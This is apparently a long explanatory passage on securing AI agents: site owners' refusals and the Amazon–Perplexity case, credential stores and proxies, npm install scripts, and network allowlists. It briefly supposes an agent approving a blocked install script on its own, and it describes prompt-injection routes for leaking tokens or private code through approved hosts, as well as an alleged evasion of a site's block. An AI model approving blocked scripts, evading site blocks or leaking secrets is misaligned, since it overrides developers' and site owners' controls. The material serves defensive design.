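A website's owner can refuse an agent even if the user has approved everything the agent does. The user's permission covers their own computer and account, but the servers belong to the site's owner, who may allow the user and still refuse software acting for them. When the developer lets an agent answer a customer through a support site, the harness and the browser apply the developer's permissions, but neither normally checks whether the site's owner accepts agents.

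Owners can express or enforce a refusal in several ways.

| Rule or measure | Kind | If an agent ignores it or tries to get past it |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, a file of requests to automated visitors | Voluntary | Nothing happens automatically |
| Permission manifest, a proposed file of rules for agents | Voluntary | Nothing happens automatically |
| Terms of service | Contract | The owner may close the user's account or sue |
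| Sign-in page | Technical barrier | It stops an agent without a login, but not one using the user's session |
| Blocks, speed limits and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out software) | Technical barrier | The request fails if the measure catches the agent |

### What robots.txt can express

Site owners have used robots.txt since 1994. It is a plain text file at the root of a website, written mainly for crawlers, the programs with which search engines collect pages. A shop's file might contain these lines:

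```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/
Crawl-delay: 10
```

The asterisk means the rules apply to every crawler. In the second line, the owner asks crawlers to stay out of the account pages. In the third, the owner asks them to wait ten seconds between requests, an instruction that some crawlers don't support. The owner can also write separate rules for a named crawler.

The rules in robots.txt cover which addresses a program may fetch, but not what it may do on a page. The shop could use them to ask crawlers to avoid its checkout page, but not to let an agent fill a shopping cart while requiring a person to confirm the order.

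Compliance is voluntary. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* that the big search engines have consistently followed robots.txt, while scrapers, which try to gather as much data as possible, often ignore it. They conclude that such a file helps parties whose interests already align, but can't bring conflicting interests into line.

### What a permission manifest adds

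Marro and colleagues propose a second file, agent-permissions.json, for agents that click and type. Suppose the website with the repaired menu is a small shop. Its owner is happy for agents to compare products but wants people to place the orders. The main part of the shop's manifest could look like this:

```
"resource_rules": [
  { "verb": "read_content",  "selector": "*",    "allowed": true },
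  { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#buy", "allowed": false }
],
"action_guidelines": [
  { "directive": "MUST NOT", "description": "Place an order." }
]
```

Each resource rule has a verb, which names an action, and a selector, which uses a notation familiar to web designers to identify the parts of the page the rule applies to. The first rule allows agents to read everything, and the second forbids them from clicking the Buy button. A rule can also set conditions, such as a maximum of ten clicks an hour or confirmation by a person. A separate part of the file can direct agents to any interface the site has for programs, such as an MCP server.

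The guideline at the end covers cases that the rules miss. An agent might place an order by submitting the form without clicking the button, and the manifest format treats submitting a form as a separate action from clicking. "Place an order" covers both, but a model has to interpret it.

Resource rules are stronger than guidelines, much as harness rules are stronger than written instructions. The software that operates the browser can check each click against the resource rules and block any that they forbid, but it can only pass guidelines to the model as text. A hostile site could also use the guidelines for prompt injection, so Marro and colleagues advise agent makers to treat the manifest as untrusted.

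Even the firmer check runs on the agent's side, so an agent whose maker leaves it out can still click Buy. Marro and colleagues accept this, but they expect makers to comply because sites would then have less reason to block their agents and could concentrate on blocking those that break the rules. But to enforce its manifest, which forbids agents from clicking Buy, the shop would still have to distinguish an agent's click from a person's.

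### How a site recognises an agent

The simplest way for an agent to identify itself is to give its name. With each request, a browser sends a user-agent string, a short text that identifies the browser and its version. An agent's maker can add the agent's name to this string, and a site can then block or admit that agent with a single rule. But the maker can also leave the name out, and another program can copy it.

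Signed requests prevent the copying. The agent's maker signs each request with a private key, and the site checks the signature against a public key that the maker has published. An impostor without the private key can't produce a valid signature. But this identifies only agents that sign. A site can infer little from a missing signature, because people's browsers don't normally sign their requests either.

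Sites can detect agents that don't identify themselves by looking for behaviour that is unusual in people. In phone apps, the signs include very straight swipes, taps of almost no duration and long pauses while a model chooses its next action, according to *ActReal* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). CAPTCHAs are a weaker obstacle than they used to be. The same paper cites a test in which AI systems solved 60.7% of 2,600 visual puzzles of 26 types.

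An agent in the user's own browser is especially hard to recognise because its requests come from the same computer and internet address as the user's, with the same login cookie. The user may also take over partway through a task, so one visit can contain both a person's clicks and an agent's. Stricter detection will block more agents, but also more people who click in an unusual way.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

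The main court case on this question concerns Comet, a browser that the AI company Perplexity released in 2025. Comet's optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon in the user's account. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that it would not permit the company's AI products in its store, and objected again afterwards. A user-agent string showing when the Assistant was active would have let Amazon block it, but Perplexity chose not to send one.

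Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for someone. The suit relied on the federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and on a similar Californian law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity had intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation.

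In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continued. The judge found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, a user's permission can't replace the site's. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended the ban during Perplexity's appeal and overturned it on 4 August.

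The appeal depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. According to the court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

Perplexity argued that it had therefore never entered Amazon's computers. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout without Apple becoming the shopper. Amazon replied that Safari displays pages, while the Assistant acts autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers, so its actions are Perplexity's.

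Amazon also had a precedent from 2016, when the Ninth Circuit held the company Power Ventures liable under the CFAA. Power's users had agreed to share a promotion with their Facebook friends, and Power kept triggering the messages after Facebook had told it to stop. But Smith noted that the court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers, and had mostly discussed authorisation.

The court sided with Perplexity. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and Smith treated the Assistant as a tool that helps the user access Amazon. Courts also read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour, and Smith worried that Amazon's reading could criminalise customers for shopping with Comet.

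Smith limited the ruling to the facts before the court, leaving open whether Perplexity could be liable under other kinds of law and whether a company with more control over its agent would be accessing the site itself. The second question matters for agents that browse from their makers' servers, as some in the previous section do. Because those servers contact the website, the argument that worked for Comet, which runs on the user's computer, may not protect the makers.

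### Where the case stands

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

The August opinion left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the complaint as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

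Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about conduct by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had removed some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet finally decided whether Perplexity broke the law or a contract, and Comet is not under an injunction.

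### How Amazon blocked Muse

On 20 September, without waiting for a court ruling, Amazon began blocking Muse, the Meta agent whose access to Mac messages caused a dispute the same month. Amazon had asked Meta to remove it from the places where Muse could shop, but Meta declined. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating the Conditions of Use they had agreed to.

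The block was a technical barrier, and the notice gave the contractual reason for it. Because the contract is with the customer, customers whose agents ignore such terms may put their own accounts at risk, whatever happens to the agent's maker.

Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing, but still managed to block it. According to Smith, Amazon also identified and blocked Comet's Assistant at first, and the companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly changed the user-agent string to avoid the block. An agent that hides its name is therefore harder to refuse. A large company with staff to work on detection can sometimes do it, but a small shop probably can't.

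### Should the site or the user decide?

Amazon argues that a business should be able to choose its intermediaries. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which Amazon believes should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Amazon has its own agent that shops on other companies' sites, and that Amazon says the agent identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

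Site owners also have practical reasons for wanting control:

- **Security.** An agent in a customer's account can see order histories and may follow planted instructions. Amazon objected that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details, although Meta says the agent can use passwords without seeing them.
- **Liability.** If an agent buys the wrong product, the customer may blame the shop or demand a refund. Amazon argued that Comet's Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method.
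- **Cost.** One automated form submission is harmless, but hundreds a second can overwhelm a server. Detection is expensive too, and Amazon's staff spent many hours building tools to block Comet.

The risks are real, but Amazon had little evidence that Comet had caused such harm. Smith called its evidence of lost goodwill and security risks weak. Only one of the security examples from Amazon's expert involved a shopping site, and it wasn't Amazon. The cost argument is stronger against agents that make many requests than against one that buys a single item for a customer.

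The case for user choice is that people may delegate to an agent what they may do themselves. Amazon's customers may look up and order a product by hand, or use a browser that fills in the forms. EFF, a digital-rights group that supported Perplexity in court, argues that users operate the Assistant in the same sense. This argument is most convincing when the user asks for a particular purchase and confirms it, and less so when the agent makes many choices without the user watching, because the site is then dealing mostly with the agent's judgement.

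Competition is another reason to be wary of letting sites refuse any agent they choose. Amazon sells its own AI shopping tools, so it gains if customers can't use a rival's. It also earns money from advertising in its store, and Perplexity said Amazon opposed agents because they "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon's objection that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages partly supports this claim, although Amazon says those pages benefit customers.

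Marro and colleagues warn that sites which block all automation stop accessibility tools along with harmful programs. For example, someone who can't see a page or operate a mouse might ask an agent to find the right menu and fill in a form. A manifest could allow the agent to open menus and fill in fields but require the person to confirm before it submits anything.

Both sides could gain if agents identified themselves and sites admitted those that followed reasonable rules. But an agent that identifies itself is also the easiest to block. Marro and colleagues name online shops among the sites most likely to welcome a manifest, because agents can bring them sales. They expect sites that depend on advertising to be less interested, and Amazon both runs a shop and sells advertising. As long as a site can use an agent's name to shut out a competitor, the agent's maker has a reason to withhold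 that name.

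## How can an agent use a password or key without reading it?

The developer's agent has repaired the menu and now must send the change to GitHub, the service that hosts the website's code. GitHub accepts changes only with a valid credential, such as a token. The developer could paste the token into the conversation, but the harness would then send it to the model's provider, and an attacker might plant text that gets the agent to pass the token on.

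Another program can hold the secret and use it when the agent asks. SSH users have done this for decades with a helper program called ssh-agent (the name has nothing to do with AI). It holds their private keys and signs login requests, so the server never needs the keys. Docker's virtual machines for AI agents can connect to this helper. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, processes inside the machine can request signatures but can't read or copy a private key.

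Someone who has read a key can use it from any computer until the owner revokes it. An agent that can only request signatures can no longer use the key once the developer shuts down its virtual machine. Until then, it can log in to any server that accepts the key and that its network rules let it reach.

### Which programs can read a stored secret?

macOS, Windows and desktop Linux each offer a credential store that encrypts secrets on disk. This protects them from a thief who copies the disk and from other ordinary users of the computer. The stores differ much more in how they treat a program that runs in the owner's account, as an agent normally does.

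**macOS** has two keychains with different rules, as Apple's *TN3137* explains. In the older, file-based keychain, each protected item has its own access control list. An entry in the list names operations, such as signing with a key, and the apps trusted to perform them. Apple's *Access Control Lists* describes how macOS decides:

1. If no entry covers the operation, macOS refuses it.
2. If an entry covers the operation and names the app, macOS allows it without a prompt.
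3. If an entry covers the operation but doesn't name the app, macOS asks the user, who can choose Deny, Allow or Always Allow.

Choosing Always Allow adds the app to the trusted list, so it gets the item without a prompt from then on. This is risky for a general-purpose command-line tool because the list identifies the tool, not the program that started it. An agent that later runs the same tool could therefore get the item without a prompt.

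The newer data protection keychain, which iCloud Keychain requires, uses an app's code signature to assign it to access groups, and the app can reach only the items in those groups. Only apps from the same developer can share items, according to Apple's *Keychain data protection*. An item can also require Touch ID or the user's password. Command-line tools normally lack the signed app structure that this keychain needs, so most commands a coding agent runs can't use it.

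**Windows** Credential Manager holds two kinds of credential, described in Microsoft's *Kinds of Credentials*. Domain credentials sign the user in to a company's network. Only code inside the Local Security Authority, the Windows process that handles sign-ins, can read their passwords, but Windows can use these credentials to connect other programs to a company server without showing them the password. Generic credentials are defined by apps for their own services, and any process that the user runs can read them. A GitHub token would normally be a generic credential.

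According to Microsoft, the function that reads a credential uses the set of credentials for the caller's sign-in session. An agent that runs under a separate account in its own session, as in the agent workspace, therefore gets a different set from its user's.

Many Windows programs keep secrets in their own files and encrypt them with the Data Protection API (DPAPI). When a program encrypts data for one user, any process running as that user on the same computer can decrypt it, as Microsoft's *Some choices for encrypting data* (2024) explains. A program can require an additional secret for decryption, but Microsoft's *Windows Data Protection* (2001) warns that this adds little protection if the program saves that secret in an unprotected file.

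**Linux** desktops share a standard called the Secret Service, under which programs request secrets from a background service such as GNOME Keyring. *Secret Service API Draft* (Walter and Leupold, 2026) describes how the service can lock a collection of secrets until the user unlocks it, for example with a master password. The standard doesn't require access control between programs, so once one program has unlocked a collection, the service may open it to that program alone or to all programs.

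Any application with the user's privileges can read any unlocked secret in GNOME Keyring, according to the project's answer quoted in *Question about Gnome Keyring* (tethys, 2023), a forum thread that asked whether a malicious application could read other applications' passwords. GNOME calls it "security theater" to suggest that one program can keep information from another in the same session, since a hostile program could read the other's memory or watch its windows.

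That argument is convincing for two ordinary programs but less so for a sandboxed agent, which lacks some of the powers of the user's session. A sandbox can provide the separation that the keyring lacks. Programs normally reach the Secret Service through a Unix socket, so Zed's ban on these sockets should also keep sandboxed commands away from the keyring. A test with a fake key can confirm this.

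| Store | What decides | Can another program in the same account read the secret? |
|---|---|---|
| macOS file-based keychain | The item's list of trusted apps | Only if the user approves or already has |
| macOS data protection keychain | The access groups in the app's signature | No, unless it is in the same group |
| Windows domain credentials | Whether the code runs inside the Local Security Authority | No, but Windows may use them on its behalf |
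| Windows generic credentials | The sign-in session | Yes |
| Files encrypted with DPAPI | The user account, or any account on the computer if the app chose that | Yes, unless it lacks an additional secret |
| GNOME Keyring | The user account, and whether the keyring is unlocked | Yes, once it is unlocked |

### Files and environment variables

Only file permissions protect a secret stored in a plain file, and most coding agents' sandboxes let commands read nearly the whole disk by default. Programs sometimes create such files with little notice. For example, if a Linux server has no Secret Service, Docker's tool prints a warning and saves credentials in a private folder without a password, so any process that can read the file can recover them.

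An agent's commands also inherit any tokens in the terminal's environment variables. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide for open-source projects that use Claude Code, therefore recommends starting the harness through a small program that removes variables such as GitHub and cloud tokens from the harness's environment but leaves them in the developer's other terminals.

Moving a token from a file into the keychain helps only if the agent's commands can't retrieve it from there. On Windows and Linux, preventing this depends mainly on the sandbox or on a separate account.

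### How browsers protect login cookies

Chrome encrypts its login cookies with the Keychain on macOS and a keyring on Linux. On Windows, it used DPAPI alone until 2024, so malicious software in the user's account could decrypt the cookies.

Google (2024) added app-bound encryption to Chrome 127 on Windows in July 2024. A service with system privileges records Chrome's identity in the encrypted data, checks the identity of any program that later tries to decrypt it, and refuses other programs in the same account. Google acknowledged that malicious software could still succeed if it gained system privileges or inserted its own code into Chrome, but expected antivirus software to detect such behaviour more easily. The protection is therefore weaker against an agent that the developer runs as an administrator.

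A second protection makes stolen cookies less useful. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, write that software alone can't reliably prevent cookie theft on any operating system, since malicious software can read the files and memory where browsers keep cookies. In their system, Chrome creates a pair of keys at sign-in. It gives the site the public key and keeps the private key in the computer's security chip, which the key can't leave. The site issues only short-lived cookies, and Chrome has to prove that it has the private key before it gets a new cookie. A thief on another computer can't do this, so a stolen cookie soon stops working.

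Chrome 146 brought this to Windows in April 2026, with macOS to follow. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that it was on by default in Chrome on Windows for users of Google Workspace, the company's paid office service. Ackerman and colleagues report a significant fall in session theft but give no figure. Each website has to adopt the system, so many login cookies won't have this protection.

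Neither measure restricts an agent that works inside the signed-in browser, because Chrome sends and renews the cookie for the agent. The agent can use the developer's bank session without reading the cookie.

### How a credential proxy works

A credential proxy lets an agent use a key in a similar way, but its owner can decide which requests get the key. Docker's documentation describes one in detail. Suppose the agent has to open a pull request on GitHub so that the developer's colleagues can review the repaired menu.

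1. The developer saves the GitHub token on the computer, outside the sandbox. Docker keeps it in the operating system's credential store.
2. Inside the sandbox, the agent finds only a placeholder, the text "proxy-managed", where the token would normally be.
3. The agent runs a command that sends the request to GitHub, with the placeholder as its credential.
4. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, intercepts the request and checks whether its destination is one of the hosts that may receive the token.
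5. If so, the proxy fetches the real token, writes it over the placeholder and forwards the request.
6. GitHub checks the token and opens the pull request, and the proxy passes the reply back to the agent.

Only one line of the request changes on the way:

```
From the agent:   Authorization: Bearer proxy-managed
To GitHub:        Authorization: Bearer (the real token)
```

If a planted instruction makes the agent send its credential to a stranger's server, the stranger receives only the placeholder, which is useless. The agent also exposes only the placeholder if it prints its environment variables or saves them in a file.

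Encryption complicates the fourth and fifth steps. A program normally encrypts its request so that only the destination can read it, which prevents an ordinary proxy from adding the token. The credential proxy therefore has to decrypt the request, add the token and encrypt it again. Anthropic explains that this works only if the programs in the sandbox trust a certificate from the proxy. Alternatively, Anthropic suggests giving the agent a tool, such as an MCP server, that runs outside the sandbox and makes the authenticated request itself. This avoids the decryption, but someone has to provide a tool for each service.

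The service's reply can also reveal the secret, for example in an error message that repeats the request. For secrets that users set up for their own services, Docker's proxy masks the secret in the reply, including in several common encodings. Docker warns that this can't catch every form, such as a secret split between two fields.

Docker's proxy can also run a program on the developer's computer to fetch the secret from a password manager. Docker advises keeping that program out of any folder the agent can write to. Otherwise the agent could change a program that runs outside its sandbox, as it could with an unprotected Git hook.

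A proxy alone doesn't prevent the agent from finding the real key elsewhere. fnox's *Credential proxy* describes a tool that starts Claude Code or Codex with placeholders, and says it doesn't stop other access by the same user. If the developer runs the agent on Linux without a sandbox, the agent can bypass the proxy and read the real token from an unlocked GNOME Keyring. The placeholder protects the token only if a sandbox also blocks access to where the token is stored.

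### Nono and Claude Code

Nono is an open-source program that confines agents with Landlock or Seatbelt. According to Help Net Security's *Nono*, each tool the agent calls receives a "phantom" credential and access to only the files and network addresses it needs. Both the credential and the access expire when the call ends. Luke Hinds, who co-founded the company behind Nono, says a proxy outside the sandbox gets the real credential from the system's keychain or a password manager and adds it only to the request for the approved service.

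Giving each tool call only the credentials it needs limits the harm from planted text. A tool that reads bug reports doesn't need the token that publishes code, so an instruction hidden in a report can't make that tool publish anything. But the agent could still call the publishing tool afterwards, and that tool would have the token.

Claude Code's cloud version handles Git credentials with a proxy that checks the Git operation as well as the destination. Inside the sandbox, Git signs in to the proxy with a limited, custom-built credential. The proxy verifies this credential and checks, for instance, that the agent is sending changes only to the session's branch. It then attaches the real token and contacts GitHub, as Anthropic described when it launched the service in October 2025. If a planted instruction led the agent to try to overwrite the branch that feeds the live website, the proxy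 would block the attempt.

In environments that Anthropic hosts, the user's GitHub credentials stay encrypted on the company's servers and never enter the virtual machine where Claude works, according to Anthropic's current documentation. The user therefore has to trust Anthropic, rather than the agent, with the credentials.

The proxy doesn't protect secrets in the project itself. Claude Code sometimes uploads a local project to start a cloud session. The upload includes any file version committed to Git, so a database password that someone once committed would reach the agent in readable form. On macOS, Linux and WSL, Claude Code leaves out uncommitted changes to files with names typical of keys or passwords, but on native Windows it uploads those changes too.

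On a developer's own computer, Apache Magpie's setup uses a simpler arrangement for gh, GitHub's command-line program. Claude Code's rules and sandbox block access to the folder where gh keeps its token, but gh itself runs outside the sandbox and can read it. The agent can therefore use gh to open a pull request without seeing the token.

### What can the agent still do with the key?

If the proxy checks only the destination, the agent can do almost anything the key permits. Suppose the developer's token can change every repository the company owns. The agent needs it for one pull request, but the proxy would also attach it to a request that deletes another repository or copies private code to a public page, because all of these requests go to GitHub, an approved destination.

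According to Apache Magpie, GitHub is on the list of allowed hosts, so the network limits don't restrict what gh does there, and the main protection is a person who confirms each change. Anthropic likewise warns developers to make sure an agent with a broad credential for an approved host can't use that host to send data out.

A proxy can apply narrower rules based on a web request's method, such as GET to fetch data or DELETE to remove it, and its path, which identifies what the request concerns. Nono's source code, on docs.rs, includes rules for both. By default, NVIDIA's OpenShell lets an agent read from GitHub but not change anything there. In NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, Claude Code tries to send a new file to GitHub, and the proxy blocks the request before it reaches GitHub's servers.

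In that guide, however, the user pastes the GitHub token into the conversation with Claude. The proxy limits what the agent can do with the token from inside the sandbox, but the model and the company that runs it have both read the token. If it leaked, someone outside the sandbox could use it without going through the proxy. Developers therefore need to keep a secret hidden as well as control its use.

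| Limit on the token | What it prevents | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy checks the host | Sending the token to another server | Anything the token permits on GitHub |
| The proxy also checks the method and path | Actions outside the chosen functions, such as deleting a repository | Misuse the permitted functions, such as reading private code |
| The proxy checks the Git branch | Changes to other branches | Put bad code on the permitted branch |
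| GitHub gives the token a narrow scope | Actions outside the scope, even if the proxy fails | Anything within the scope |

The narrow scope is the most dependable of these limits because GitHub enforces it wherever the request comes from. It also suits a task like the menu repair, which concerns one repository. Many cloud services add an expiry time, so a token stops working soon after the task. The developer should also check which agents share the credential. Docker makes stored service credentials available to all of a user's sandboxes by default, but users can restrict each credential to a single sandbox.

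### Can a password manager sign in for an agent?

A password manager can do for website passwords what the proxy does for keys. It stores the password and fills it in on the right site, while the agent only asks to sign in. Google Password Manager does this for Chrome's built-in agent. Parker explains that the agent's model has no direct access to the stored passwords.

Once the password manager has filled in the password, an agent that reads the web page may find it there. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Anthropic's Claude extension and OpenAI's Atlas could read a password displayed as dots, so a password manager isn't enough by itself. The browser also has to keep the filled field out of what it sends to the model.

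After the sign-in, the agent has the same session as if it had typed the password itself. It can read the customer's messages or change a delivery address, subject to the browser's other checks. Hiding the password still helps somewhat during the session, because many sites require it again before changing the password or the account's email address. This protection only works if the password manager doesn't fill in the password automatically.

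Apple lets an AI agent replace weak or compromised passwords. 9to5Mac's *Security Bite* tested the feature in the first beta of iOS 27 in June 2026. After the user taps once in the Passwords app, the agent visits the affected websites, generates a new password for each account and saves it in iCloud Keychain.

Some of these sites also send a one-time code by text message or email to confirm who is signing in, so the app asks for temporary access to these codes in Messages or Mail before it starts. The access lasts longer if the agent has more passwords to change. This permission is much narrower than the Full Disk Access that ChatGPT needs to read messages on a Mac, because it covers only these codes and lasts for a limited time.

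Apple's approach still gives one agent both the password and the code that a site uses to recognise the account's owner. Sites ask for the code to keep out anyone who has only the password, but an agent with both can take full control of the account. The risk is easier to justify here than for a general browser agent, because Apple's agent has one fixed task and the user can't give it other instructions. Websites could still try to mislead it with planted text, and 9to5Mac reports no test results for such attacks.

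Mistakes could also lock people out of their accounts. The agent can't get codes from a separate authenticator app, so 9to5Mac expected some password changes to fail. 9to5Mac was also concerned that one tap could send the agent to company accounts if employees save work passwords on a personal iPhone. The first beta had no reported setting for employers to turn the feature off, although blocking iCloud Keychain might have the same effect.

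## What may an agent download, and what data may leave the machine?

A credential proxy can hide a token from an agent, but the agent can still read the project's code and usually most other files on the disk. Network access determines whether any of that data can leave the computer. Blocking all connections would be safest, but the agent repairing the website's menu may need to download a library, which carries its own risks.

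### Why installing a package runs someone else's code

Developers build most websites partly from packages, which are ready-made code that other people publish in a registry. Suppose the agent uses npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, to add a menu package. npm downloads the package, the packages it depends on, and whatever those depend on in turn. Any of them can contain an install script, a program that runs during installation.

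Very few packages need an install script, mostly those that compile C or C++ code. Nesbitt (2026) pointed this out in *npm's defaults are bad*, when npm still ran all install scripts by default. Nesbitt's example is a compromised release of the package axios, which pulled in another package with a malicious install script. People who installed that release also got a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the computer.

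An install script, like any other process, inherits the limits of the command that started it. Developers should therefore keep npm in the agent's sandbox even when an installation fails there, and allow access only to the host or folder the installation needs.

GitHub, which owns npm, changed the default in July 2026. Version 12 runs a dependency's install script only if the project allows it, and refuses dependencies from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses unless the user allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) says the block also covers the compiling step that npm used to start automatically for some packages without an install script. The package manager pnpm made the same decision in January 2025, according to Robert.

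Developers approve scripts package by package. By default, npm ties each approval to the installed version, so a new version, which might come from an attacker, needs a new approval. But npm records the approvals in package.json, a file in the project folder that the agent can normally edit. If a build fails because npm skipped a script, the agent may approve the script itself, perhaps because the package's instructions recommend it. The new default helps against packages that are installed unnoticed, but it doesn't replace the sandbox.

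It also applies only during installation. The package's ordinary code runs later, when someone builds or tests the website. The developer might do this outside the sandbox, just as they might run build scripts that an agent has edited. Docker can have the agent work on a private copy of the project instead of the developer's own folder.

### How a proxy checks a connection

Claude Code's command sandbox shows how a network rule works. Suppose the agent runs npm to install the menu package.

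1. **No direct route.** On Linux, the command runs in a network namespace with no connection to the outside. On a Mac, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to a proxy on the same computer.
2. **The request.** Claude Code sets environment variables that direct programs to the proxy. npm reads them and asks the proxy to connect it to registry.npmjs.org.
3. **The list.** The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, compares the host name with its lists of allowed and denied hosts.
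4. **A listed host.** The proxy looks up the host's address. It refuses if the name leads only back to the computer itself or to certain other local addresses, and otherwise makes the connection.
5. **An unlisted host.** In Manual mode, the command waits while Claude Code asks the user, who can allow the host for the session or permanently. With a strict allowlist, the proxy refuses without asking.

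The list of allowed hosts starts empty, so the developer's first installation triggers a prompt about npm's registry. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the hosts that the agent requests for a command, and its approval applies only to that command. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the proxy allows unlisted hosts unless the user or an organisation has locked the list.

The rule depends on the sandbox having no direct route to the network. Most database drivers ignore the proxy variables, so in this sandbox they can't connect even to an allowed host. If there were a direct route, programs that ignore the variables could bypass the proxy. Anthropic gives the example of Node.js, whose built-in function for web requests ignores the variables by default.

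Like the file limits, these network limits apply to commands. Claude Code's web-fetching tool follows the harness's permission rules, so it may still reach a host that the sandbox blocks. Codex's web search is also separate from its commands' network access. By default, it uses an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to planted instructions but still tells users not to trust the results.

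### What a list of hosts can't distinguish

A list of approved hosts works well for keeping an agent from connecting to any other server. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives the example of a bug report with a planted command that would send part of the project's history to an attacker's server. If that server isn't on the list, the proxy refuses the connection even when the agent runs the command.

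The protection is much weaker when the attacker uses an approved service. Suppose the developer allows github.com so that the agent can fetch a library. An attacker could open a GitHub account and plant instructions for the agent to send the company's private code to a repository there. Encryption hides the repository, the account and the content from the proxy, so it checks only the host name and would treat the upload like the download.

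Anthropic warns that the proxy relies on the host name the program supplies, so hostile code may be able to reach hosts outside the list.

Wildcards, which cover many hosts with one entry, make the problem worse. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* includes `*.amazonaws.com` and `*.googleapis.com` in the default list for Claude Code's cloud sessions. These entries cover storage and other services that Amazon and Google offer to any customer, including an attacker. Docker's default list also contains `*.googleapis.com`, and Docker advises users to remove the entries they don't need.

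The meaning of a domain entry also varies between products. In Codex's local network rules, "example.com" matches only that host, but in the firewall of GitHub's cloud agent it also allows every subdomain. A company that copies its list from one agent to another may allow more hosts than it intended.

Some products offer narrower rules:

- **Paths.** GitHub's cloud agent can limit access to one part of a site, such as a single project in a company's package registry.
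- **Methods.** Codex's cloud version can restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally fetch information. This blocks ordinary uploads, though a web address can still carry a small amount of data.
- **Repositories.** In Claude Code's cloud version, a separate GitHub proxy limits requests for GitHub's data to the repositories attached to the session.

For other services, a company can run its own proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic. If a developer replaces Claude Code's built-in proxy with another one, Claude Code's host lists and prompts no longer apply to traffic sent through the replacement. The replacement then has to do all the filtering, and a mistake in it could leave the agent with less protection than before.

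### The defaults compared

| Agent | Hosts that commands can reach by default | Access during setup | What happens with another host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer | None | No separate setup phase | Codex asks the user |
| Codex in the cloud | None | The whole internet | Blocked |
| Claude Code on the user's computer, with the sandbox on and in Manual mode | None | No separate setup phase | Claude Code asks the user |
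| Claude Code in the cloud | Registries, code hosts, cloud services and others on its "Trusted" list | The same hosts | Blocked |
| GitHub's cloud agent | GitHub, registries and others on a recommended list | The firewall doesn't apply | Blocked, with a warning on the pull request |
| Docker Sandboxes, with the preselected "Balanced" setting | Model providers, registries, code hosts and common cloud services | Add-ons called kits can install software and add hosts | Blocked |

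Codex's cloud version installs packages in a setup phase with full internet access. Before the agent starts, it removes the secrets the developer stored for setup and normally turns off internet access. A planted instruction therefore can't make the agent leak those secrets over the network. But an install script may have both the secrets and an internet connection, so the developer needs to check packages most carefully during setup, before the agent runs.

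The firewall for GitHub's cloud agent has a similar gap. GitHub says it covers only processes that the agent starts through its command tool, not setup steps or MCP servers. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may get past it. When the firewall blocks a connection, a warning on the pull request shows the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, which helps a reviewer spot a missing permission or an attempted leak.

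Claude Code's cloud version uses the same network setting for its setup script and the agent. This avoids a phase with unlimited access, but it lets the agent reach a long list of hosts for the whole session. After setup, Anthropic saves a copy of the disk and reuses it in later sessions for roughly seven days, so a bad package installed during setup could carry over into those sessions.

For the menu repair, Codex's arrangement seems safer if the developer knows which packages the project needs. The agent can then build and test the site offline. The arrangement is less convenient if the agent discovers partway through that a library is missing.

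Users can easily weaken these defaults by accident. If a Codex user turns on network access for local commands but not the separate proxy feature, the commands can connect to any host. Claude Code's proxy checks commands only if the user has turned on the command sandbox.

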